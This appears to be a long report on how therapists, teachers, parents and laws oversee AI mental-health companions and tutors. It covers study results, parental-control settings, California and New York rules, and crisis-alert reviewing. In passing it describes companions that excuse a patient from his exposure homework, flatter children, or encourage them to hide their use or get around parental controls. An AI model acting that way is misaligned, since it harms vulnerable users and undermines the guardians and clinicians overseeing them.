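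The therapist has almost no control once the conversation starts. For example, the patient may tell the companion one morning that he slept badly and the bus will be full. A good reply might suggest a quieter bus at eleven, but if the companion instead tells him to be kind to himself and try next week, nobody is there to stop it.

What the therapist learns before the next session depends on what the software passes on. The full record would show her that the companion excused her patient from the ride. From a summary, she might learn only that he discussed his anxiety and did not complete the exercise, and not that the companion played a part. If she receives only flags about danger, she will hear nothing. Even the full record can't show whether he took a ride he claims to have taken.

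At the session she can ask him about the bus, shorten the ride to one stop and make the companion's instructions stricter. But by then he will have avoided the bus for another week, which tends to make this kind of fear harder to treat.

*TherAIssist* (2025) tested a similar cycle with a homework system for art therapy. Therapists could set the AI agent's conversational principles, assign tasks and write personal messages to each client. They could review the client's homework history before a weekly online session of about an hour and adjust the agent afterwards. Clients could also ignore the assigned tasks and explore on their own.

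### NHS patients who chose the app

Limbic Care, an app from the London company Limbic, supports patients between group therapy sessions in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) compared 150 patients who used the app with 94 who declined it and used ordinary worksheets. All of them attended the same kind of group sessions for depression or anxiety, and therapists offered the app to everyone.

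The therapist assigned the exercises, and the chatbot, then built on GPT-4, took patients through them in conversation. Software checked the chats for risk, and Limbic's research team monitored them. The paper does not describe therapists reading the chats, so their control came mainly from choosing the exercises.

Patients who used the app attended about two more sessions on average. Their share of missed sessions was 15 percentage points lower, and their dropout rate was 23 points lower. Their recovery rate was 25 points higher. Recovery here means starting treatment above the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety and finishing below it. Limbic's own web summary, *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025), credits the app with these differences.

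The study can't support that conclusion, because patients chose whether to use the app. The two groups were similar in age and initial symptoms, and the researchers adjusted for differences in gender and sexuality. But a patient who installs an extra app for homework is probably already more committed to therapy. Someone who gave up after the first session would be unlikely to install it, and would then count as a non-user who dropped out.

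A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the app does not affect recovery. Half of the 244 patients are committed to therapy, and 80% of them recover, compared with 20% of the other half. If 98 of the 122 committed patients choose the app, but only 52 of the other 122 do, then 59% of users and 35% of non-users recover, a gap of 24 points.

Real patients probably don't divide so sharply, so the app may have helped somewhat. Habicht and colleagues also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app did better, but this finding has the same problem, because people who stay in therapy longer have more time to complete exercises. By the sixth week, only 19% of the app's users were still working on the materials.

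### The same app, assigned at random

Limbic's researchers also ran a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of self-selection, but no therapist was involved. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. For six weeks, participants had either the app or a digital workbook covering the same material, and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

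| | NHS study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| App users | 150 patients who chose it | 322 people assigned to it |
| Comparison group | 94 patients with worksheets | 218 people with a digital workbook |
| Therapist's role | Led the group and assigned exercises | None |
| Engagement | Fewer missed sessions and dropouts | Opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it |
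| Symptoms | Recovery rate 25 points higher | No significant difference in anxiety or depression |

Over the six weeks, participants used the app for an average of 61 minutes and the workbook for an average of 16. The workbook average excludes time spent on paper, which the researchers couldn't measure, and about a tenth of that group printed the workbook out. Depression scores fell by 2.7 points on a 27-point scale in both groups. Anxiety scores, on a 21-point scale, fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook. The trial had no group that received neither, so the researchers can't tell how many people would have improved anyway.

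McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the app may need a clinician who directs patients to the right exercises. That would explain why NHS patients did better, but so would self-selection, and the researchers describe the NHS groups as self-selected. The randomised trial weakens one part of the company's case, because the app group should have improved more if spending more time on exercises were enough to help people recover. Within that group, people who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger drop in anxiety, but they were also self-selected.

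The next step should be a trial that randomises patients who all have a therapist, as Habicht and colleagues also recommend. An independent team should run it, because Limbic makes the app, its researchers led both studies, and its staff wrote the comparison workbook. Limbic's team modelled the workbook on NHS materials and reported the disappointing result openly, but a company has little reason to make the alternative to its product as engaging as possible.

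Habicht and colleagues estimated that the app could be worth £228 per patient to the NHS. This figure depends on their assumption that the app caused the entire difference in reliable recovery, a stricter measure that also requires a clear drop in symptoms.

### What Jimini says about Sage

Sage is an AI assistant that the American company Jimini Health sells to mental health providers. When it announced a $17 million funding round in March 2026, the company said that clinicians make all care decisions and can see every conversation between Sage and a patient. The company goes further in its app-store description, where it promises that the therapist will review every activity a patient does with Sage. Therapists also recommend the activities, and patients can message them directly.

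The announcement describes how Sage is meant to work but gives no figures on whether patients improve, how many conversations clinicians open, or how often Sage departs from a plan. A clinic considering Sage should ask for all three. The second figure matters because therapists may not read the conversations they have access to.

Jimini also says Sage closely follows the clinicians' plan and "does not improvise". That is a strong promise for any system built on a language model, which composes new sentences in every conversation. A clinic could test it by having staff play patients who try to talk Sage out of an exercise. The company also describes Sage as compliant with state regulations, but Illinois bans AI therapy conversations and would allow Sage only in a much reduced form.

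### Few of the chatbots studied had a person watching

Human monitoring is uncommon even in research on chatbots built for mental health. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and identified seven systems with some human oversight. Most of the other studies reported no oversight while people were using the chatbot.

The seven systems differed greatly in how much a person could monitor them or intervene. Therapists using ExpandXR, an augmented reality system for practising feared situations, watched throughout and could make a scene easier or end it. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and clinicians checked all of Therabot's replies. For Clare R and the Chinese chatbot Emohaa, moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged messages. For Limbic Care, the company did the monitoring. ComPeer's researchers only stayed in contact with participants.

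The review covers published studies found by July 2025, so it can't show how common monitoring is among products on sale. Some teams may also have monitored chats without reporting it. But only two of the studies described a formal process for recording harmful events. A report of no problems offers little reassurance when nobody monitored the chats or kept track of harm.

Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that, outside research, services could afford to have staff read every message. They suggest that software sort the conversations and send the riskier ones to a person. This makes monitoring affordable, but the reply that excused the patient who avoids buses would probably never reach his therapist, since nothing in it looks dangerous.

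### What teachers can set and see

Teachers usually control an AI tutor through written instructions, but the tutor may still give too much help. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a possible alternative, in which a teacher uses separate controls to steer the tutor towards a kind of response, such as a small hint or a request that the pupil explain more. The researchers asked people who had taught maths to younger pupils to compare a tutor they had steered this way with one they had not steered.

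Products differ in what they show teachers. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, lets teachers read pupils' chat histories. The histories help a teacher check one pupil's misunderstanding, but a teacher with 30 pupils has little time to read them all, and they don't show what a pupil can do unaided.

Some evidence suggests that guidance on how to use AI matters more than access to it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. On a test without AI, students who had used ChatGPT with brief written advice on how to learn from it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who could only browse the web. Students who used ChatGPT without the advice gained almost nothing. The session lasted less than an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about effects over a school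 term. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report that AI designed by instructors improved learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone's classrooms

The best evidence on companions that follow a teacher's plan comes from a randomised trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with the teacher in the room. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that is meant to ask questions instead of giving answers. In half of the 48 maths classes, teachers used it for about two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons.

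Before each lesson, the teacher set the learning objectives, wrote the first prompts for pupils to type, and prepared questions for the chalkboard. After introducing the topic, she put pupils in pairs with a shared tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. She walked around to help pairs who were stuck or off task, then led a class discussion. She could not control each AI reply, but she could look over a pupil's shoulder and correct a misunderstanding within minutes.

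Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a maths test taken without AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice this estimate. About 97% of the messages were on topic. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

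The trial tested Gemini as part of a package that also included pair work, prepared lessons and class discussion. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' part was essential, and *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) calls the package a teacher-led intervention. Teachers of both groups received the same training, which makes the comparison fairer. But no class used the same lesson structure without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. It also provides no evidence for giving pupils a tutor to use alone at home.

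Stronger pupils gained more. The estimated benefit was about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.06 for one who started equally far below. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker pupils back. A teacher may therefore need to spend most of her time with struggling pairs, and might do better to teach some of them without the tablet.

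### School wellbeing chatbots with staff on duty

A teacher can check a maths chat in class, but a pupil who is being bullied may write from home in the evening, when no teacher is there to check. Some American schools pay for Sonny, a text service from Sonar Mental Health. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 4,500 pupils in nine school districts could use it. AI suggests replies, and Sonar's staff, who have backgrounds in fields such as psychology and social work, decide what to send.

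Sonny is therefore closer to approval before sending than to monitoring and, like approval, it limits how many pupils each staff member can serve. The staff work for Sonar, not for the school, so they may write kind and sensible replies without knowing that a pupil's parents are separating or that a teacher has already moved her away from the boy who bullies her. The school's counsellor knows these things but can use them only if she hears about the conversation. Before buying such a service, a school should agree with the company on what its staff will pass on, to whom and how quickly.

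### Does anyone read the records?

Records protect a patient only if somebody reads them, and the text builds up quickly. People in Limbic's randomised trial used the app for about ten minutes a week. At that rate, a therapist's 40 patients would produce nearly seven hours of conversation a week. Even if she read three times as fast as the chats took place, she would need more than two hours, and many people talk to companions for far longer. In a study in Sierra Leone, pupils and Gemini exchanged about 590 messages a week in each class, and the researchers used another AI model to classify them.

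Busy professionals do not always read such records, as some doctors in Google's Boston clinic study reported. The usual solution is to summarise them. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists tried a system that summarised clients' homework. One looked at a client's sleep data first and, if sleep was down, checked the AI summary for possible reasons. Eight of the therapists (57%) strongly trusted the summaries. That may be too many, because a therapist who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

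Keeping a record of conversations that the therapist does not read can be worse than keeping none, because patients may assume she has read it. A patient who tells the companion that he has stopped taking his tablets, for example, may then not mention it at his next session. The companion should therefore tell him whether the therapist has read the conversation, or at least how often she reads them. She could also compare a few randomly chosen full transcripts with their summaries each week. A clinic that cannot pay for the time this takes should not advertise the companion as supervised.

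### The patient's interest in not being watched

Closer reading may also lead patients to stop writing honestly. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. Some participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), who had mental health disorders, told AI things they were not comfortable telling their therapists. If a therapist reads every word, a patient may leave out his drinking or his doubts about her, or discuss them with ChatGPT instead.

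He would probably be mistaken about his privacy there. *Engagement-Optimized Care* notes that chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection of medical records in the United States. Courts can demand them, and companies may use them to train models. A companion run by a clinic may protect him better from strangers, but it gives him less privacy from the one person whose opinion of him he cares about. Users of commercial companions do seem to want human care as well. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the meditation company Headspace of its companion Ebb, found that members wanted it to add to human care, not replace it, though that doesn't mean they would want a therapist to read everything they tell it.

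For an adult who can decide for himself, a reasonable default is for the companion to tell his therapist which exercises he did and share a short summary that he can correct first. The therapist would see the full conversation only if he agreed, apart from safety exceptions she had explained at the start. He should be able to change his mind later without losing access to the companion.

This arrangement would make the therapist less likely to catch a bad reply, such as the one that let him put off taking the bus. The clinic could partly make up for that by having other staff check a sample of conversations with identifying details removed. If the staff reported that the companion often excuses patients from exercises, the therapist could change its instructions without learning which patient had complained about her.

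## Parental controls and what guardians can decide

A clinic can choose a companion that lets its therapists assign exercises and read transcripts, but a parent is usually limited to the settings a company offers, often after the child has used the chatbot for months. Even a parent with full legal authority over a 13-year-old may be unable to see what her daughter tells ChatGPT, or to stop her from using it on a friend's phone.

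### Permission to use a companion

Companies differ in how much say they give parents over whether a child may use a companion. Teenagers can use ChatGPT from the age of 13 without linking a parent's account. Since 2025, Google has let younger children use Gemini if a parent manages their account through its Family Link service, and the parent can switch Gemini off. Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Character.AI does not allow open-ended chat for anyone under 18, even if a parent approves.

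The default matters a great deal here. A parent who does nothing has in effect said no to Meta's characters and yes to ChatGPT.

Children can get around any of these rules by claiming to be older or borrowing someone's account. Many children under 13 already use chatbots.

### Linking a parent's account

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, according to the technology site Thurrott. As OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the controls start only when the other accepts. A teenager can link with only one parent at a time, so if the parents live apart, one of them can't manage the settings or receive alerts.

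Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager ends it, but won't restore it unless the teenager agrees. Requiring the teenager's agreement seems reasonable at 17, but if a 13-year-old refuses, the parent has to use their authority outside the app, for example by taking the phone away. A teenager can also open a second account without unlinking the first, in which case the parent gets no notice.

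### Time, content and memory

While the accounts are linked, the parent manages nine settings that the teenager cannot change. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* originally listed quiet hours, voice, memory, image generation and the use of conversations for training. The company has since added others, including ones that control whether new conversations start in Study Mode and whether ChatGPT's built-in browser can visit websites.

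Quiet hours are the only time limit among the nine. The parent chooses one period when ChatGPT won't work, but she can't set a daily maximum. If she blocks it from ten at night until seven in the morning, her daughter can still use it all day Saturday, or switch to another chatbot at night. The choice of hours can also affect the girl's care. If she writes to ChatGPT when she panics at two in the morning, quiet hours might help her get back to sleep or might leave her with nobody to talk to. Someone who knows her can best judge which is more likely.

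The content filter reduces graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It is on by default, and a parent may be able to turn it off. OpenAI decides what the filter covers and can keep its other protections for under-18s even if a parent turns the filter off. The company also warns that users might be able to bypass the filter, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*.

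Memory is also on by default. If a parent turns it off, ChatGPT stops using saved memories to personalise its replies. Some setting changes apply only to new conversations, so a teenager can delay them by continuing an old conversation.

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, such as "candid" or "quirky", but the parental controls don't cover this choice. This omission is strange because a chatbot's manner probably affects a teenager's attachment to it more than its ability to generate images does.

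### What a parent can read

OpenAI does not let parents read their children's ChatGPT conversations, and alerts them only in a few serious situations, such as signs of self-harm. A parent therefore has to choose the settings with little information about how her son uses the chatbot. If it tells him that he doesn't need his counsellor, she will probably find out only if he shows her. Character.AI has offered parents a weekly summary of their teenager's interactions and time on the platform, according to the news site The American Bazaar.

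Some American conservatives want companies to give parents much more access. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* calls for accounts that let parents monitor and control a child's use of AI. It argues that without them, parents must either block AI entirely or allow it without knowing what their children encounter. The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would require family accounts for children under 13, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). Ambrose says the bill would also collect logs of their conversations.

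The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that such records would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in civil lawsuits. Ambrose, who otherwise favours parental control, worries about children whose parents do not have their best interests in mind. Monitoring also covers only the accounts a parent knows about, and a child who resents it can open another.

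### When Character.AI decided for every parent

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, notes that the company did so only after lawsuits and the death by suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III.

Unlike optional controls, the ban can protect children whose parents have never heard of Character.AI. But it takes a decision away from parents. A mother who thinks her 16-year-old benefits from practising difficult conversations with a character can no longer allow it. The ban also depends on the company recognising who is a minor. A teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult product, without the protections designed for his age.

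### What California leaves to parents

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Of the twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed in September, ten set extra duties toward minors. These duties generally include giving parents tools to manage privacy and screen time.

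California went further with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). New York followed on 28 October with a law based on prohibitions. The table draws on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

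| Feature | California, main duties from 1 July 2027 | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Push notifications | Off, unless a parent turns them on | No specific rule |
| Memory | Off, unless a parent turns it on; looser rules from age 16 | Companion may not use health or personal information the child gave in an earlier session |
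| Access | A parent can switch it off for a child under 16 | No parental control required |
| Relationships | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent romantic interest | Companion may not imply any personal relationship |
| Flattery | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent disproportionate praise | Companion may not flatter the child |

California parents can change the defaults on time, notifications and memory, but cannot waive the rules on romance and praise. Other rules directly protect parents' authority by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to hide their use or get around parental controls, or from discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult.

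If no parent has linked an account, California's default settings stay in place. So a teenager who unlinks would presumably return to the two-hour limit and gain time only if the parent had set a stricter one. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a child could spend six hours a day with companions from three companies. The law's definitions also don't specify how long a break must last before a new session can start.

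The law does not require companies to give parents routine access to transcripts, but it preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information under California's privacy law.

On the same day, Newsom signed a stricter law on social media. According to Xinhua, it stops platforms from offering addictive feeds and autoplay to users under 16 and removes the option of parental consent. A California parent will therefore be able to allow a child under 16 four hours a day with a chatbot, but not autoplay on a social media app.

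### New York's prohibitions

New York's law does not mention parents and gives them no way to consent to any of the twelve features it lists as unsafe. It applies to nearly any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, including ChatGPT, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. A company can face a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, as LaCasse also reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

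The rule on memory could prevent some supervised care. Suppose a 15-year-old is afraid of buses, and his parents and therapist want him to practise with a companion between sessions. In New York the companion could work from the therapist's written plan, but it apparently could not use what the boy told it yesterday about panicking at the bus stop. The law bars it from using health or personal information that he provided more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session, and his parents cannot authorise an exception.

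Some of the other prohibitions are hard to interpret. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, the law bans unsolicited questions about a child's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the child wrote. If a girl mentions that she has failed an exam, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking how she feels.

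Two South Carolina bills that failed in 2026 would have protected minors from manipulative features unless a parent consented, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

### Checking who is a child

All these rules depend on companies identifying children. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most state companion laws protect a minor only if the company knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is under 18. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

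New York will require companies to check a user's age before offering any of the twelve features. A company may rely on a user's own statement only if the user says they are a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards.

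California relies mainly on age information from the device or app store. A company can instead apply the child protections to everyone, and adults then get one-hour sessions until the company knows they are adults.

OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when the person is active. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age with a selfie. Ambrose objects to checking everyone's identity because this reduces adults' privacy and excludes people without documents. She would let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and require apps with age-restricted content to check for that mark.

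California's system also uses the device to pass on a child's age, and it shares a weakness with Ambrose's proposal, because a phone registered to an adult would identify a child using it as an adult. The Assembly paper cites a survey in which 60% of parents said their child under 12 uses or interacts with a smartphone, most often the parent's own.

### How many parents use the controls

The best figures on parental controls come from social media and devices, which have had them for longer. The Assembly paper cites company figures, reported in 2024, showing that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts had supervision switched on by the end of 2022. Use of device controls is more common. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, 47% of parents used screen-time controls on smartphones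 and 35% used controls on game consoles.

Device controls may be more common because a parent can set them once for many apps. Teenagers use an average of 40 apps, according to a study the paper cites, and a parent who relies on in-app controls has to find and set them in each one. Chatbot controls are likely to have the same problem, since a child might use ChatGPT for homework, a companion app in the evening and another chatbot inside a social media app.

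Even parents who turn controls on can't be sure they work. In a 2025 test published by Fairplay, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules, 64% of the safety tools on Instagram's teen accounts were ineffective and 17% worked as described. Testers using teen accounts still saw posts about self-harm and highly sexualised material. The result is only indirect evidence about parental controls on chatbots, because the test covered Instagram and included filters that parents do not operate.

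Evidence that controls reduce harm is weaker still. A 2023 review by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after parents started using controls, and that study found no effect. Most other studies asked whether parents were satisfied, and their results were mixed. In a 2024 report by Britain's media regulator, 40% of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision, and 68% knew ways to do it.

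To make the controls easier to use, California's law requires companies to promote them with reminders and tutorials and, by 2028, to begin testing whether parents and children can find and use the safety features. These tests could increase uptake, but they won't show whether the children of parents who use the controls are safer.

### Parental choice or a company's duty

Ambrose argues that parents should make most of these decisions because they know how mature their child is, why the child uses a chatbot and how closely an adult supervises. A feature that keeps one child awake may be useful to another. This is one reason she opposes legal time limits, which she also argues restrict speech and are easy to evade with extra accounts. The Cato Institute's *Internet Safety* adds that when American courts blocked earlier online safety laws, they treated parental tools as a less restrictive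 alternative to regulation.

Critics reply that this makes families responsible for products they did not design. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues that unless the law requires companies to prevent foreseeable harm, parents will have to anticipate every new way a chatbot might manipulate or endanger their child. The child protection group CHILD USA questions whether optional controls reduce risk or only make companies look diligent. Adam Raine's father told lawmakers that parental controls were "the very, very minimum", according to IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, quotes Newsom saying parents "can't compete with the engineering".

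Ambrose responds that a broad duty to prevent harm is too vague. Companies that fear lawsuits might block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality along with dangerous ones. She still wants some rules for companies, including referrals to crisis services, and parental controls that are easier to find and understand. The uncertainty over New York's law gives her argument some support. But better controls only help if parents use them, and judging by the uptake figures, many children would probably be left with the company's default settings.

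Her defence of flattery is less convincing. She cites a study in which users preferred AI models that flattered them, even when the models gave bad advice, and proposes that parents decide how much flattery to allow. The same finding is a good reason to limit flattery for children, who are probably less able to recognise the bad advice.

California's approach works well for settings where the right choice depends on the child. A two-hour default protects children whose parents never open the settings, and parents with a good reason can change it. OpenAI supported the law. Parental consent makes much less sense for a companion that tells children to keep secrets or claims to be in love with them. Parents who can't see the conversations can't judge that risk well, and few parents would knowingly accept it.

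Memory is a harder case because it can help a companion follow a treatment plan but can also make a child more attached to it. New York could allow a narrow exception when both a parent and a clinician approve memory for supervised treatment. The boy who is afraid of buses could then continue from yesterday's attempt, while ordinary companions still could not use what he had told them about his fears.

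## Alerting a person in a crisis

A therapist who promises a patient privacy normally makes an exception for danger to life. An AI companion can make that exception only through escalation, which means passing the situation to a person who can act on it. Software has to detect the danger, and the companion has to reply while the user is still there. Somebody then has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and how much to reveal. In ChatGPT, OpenAI staff usually decide whether to send an alert.

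### Alerts to parents

OpenAI began alerting parents to signs that a teenager may harm themselves in September 2025, when it introduced parental controls. Suppose a 15-year-old's account is linked to her mother's, and she tells ChatGPT that she can't see a reason to go on. ChatGPT replies at once, and OpenAI trains it to direct people in distress to a crisis line or someone they trust. If OpenAI's software detects signs that she may harm herself, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts her mother by email, text message or push notification.

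Reviewers can also alert a parent to behaviour that may indicate disordered eating, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Since July 2026, OpenAI may notify parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. It says it does not intend these alerts for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. OpenAI promises human review before it sends alerts about self-harm or disordered eating, but says the process for closed accounts may differ.

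The alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not release the transcript. OpenAI advises the mother to ask about her daughter's immediate safety, listen without judgement, help her reach a professional or a crisis line, and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. These are a guardian's decisions, but the mother has to make them knowing less about the conversation than the reviewer who alerted her.

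A parent may also get the alert late. When ChatGPT's parental controls launched, parents could expect to wait hours after the software flagged a conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. The alerts stop if the parent or teen unlinks the accounts. In 2025 the company was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

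### Trusted Contact for adults

Most adults have no guardian to alert, so in May 2026 OpenAI began offering them an optional feature (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user names one adult as a contact, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, and ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature turns on only if the contact accepts within a week. If the contact declines, the user learns only that the contact is unable to take part (OpenAI, *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*). Once the contact has accepted, either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

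If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, reviewers see the chat only after the user has received this warning. They then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. OpenAI describes no similar warning for teenagers.

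The contact learns only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* recommends asking the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If the user doesn't answer, the contact can try another way to reach them or ask someone else they trust to check. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. A contact also normally has no legal power over the user, so a friend can visit and stay the night but can't make the user see a doctor.

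Trusted Contact can help only people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter watched a colleague open a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The feature did not work in voice conversations at the time, and it is not available in workplace or university accounts.

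Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies should ideally offer such a feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name anyone. She also doubts that a chatbot can replace a trained professional in working out who the contact should be. A therapist could help with both problems by setting up the feature with a patient during a session.

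### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Linked teenager | Adult with a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who would receive an alert | The teenager and parent, by linking accounts | The user, if the contact accepts |
| Which conversations need review | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software |
| Whether to send an alert | OpenAI's reviewers, though the process may differ for closed accounts | OpenAI's reviewers |
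| What to do after an alert | The parent, as guardian | The user, with the contact's help |

OpenAI describes its reviewers only as specially trained. They are not the girl's guardians or her treating clinicians, and they may not know that she sees a counsellor on Thursdays, or that she wrote something similar last month and her family dealt with it.

The reviewers decide only whether to alert her mother. They don't choose a treatment or decide whether she goes to hospital, and that limited role suits people who know so little about her. But if they wrongly decide against an alert, her mother isn't told and has no chance to disagree.

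### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion has 1,000,000 users and 1,000 of them are in danger. The detector finds 90% of them, which gives 900 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are correct.

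If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing all the alerts takes 1,815 hours. If the alerts arrive over one week, that is full-time work for about 45 people, and a company that promises quick reviews at night needs more reviewers.

The company can make the detector stricter, but it will then miss more people in danger. The second column shows a hypothetical detector that finds 60% of the people in danger and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

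| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 38% |
| Review time | 1,815 hours | 267 hours |
| People in danger missed | 100 | 400 |

The strict detector saves about 1,550 hours of work but misses 300 more people. A company that cannot afford enough reviewers may choose it anyway, and users and parents would have no way of knowing that it had.

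Human review spares families most of the false alarms. If reviewers of the sensitive detector's alerts pass on 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones, families receive about 1,310 alerts, 62% of them correct. But the reviewers also stop 90 correct alerts. Added to the 100 people the detector missed, this means 190 of the 1,000 people in danger get no help from the system.

OpenAI has said it would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than stay silent. This is sensible if a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation, because a missed case can end in a death. But a parent who has had several false alarms may ignore the next alert, and a teenager may stop writing honestly after just one.

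### What is known about real detectors

OpenAI's announcements and help pages for the two features include no figures on how many people in danger its software misses or how many of its alerts are wrong. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Spending ten minutes on each person would take more than 4,000 full-time reviewers, so the small team depends heavily on the software to choose which conversations it sees. Schoene, a researcher, told Northeastern Global News that most language models are poor at detecting risk beyond a limited set of keywords. Newer models may do better, but without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT does.

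In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) report a small pilot of a chatbot made by their employer, Spring Health. They paid 125 American adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to use it for about an hour a week over two weeks. Software checked the conversations in real time for signs of harm, and the team had deliberately made it sensitive.

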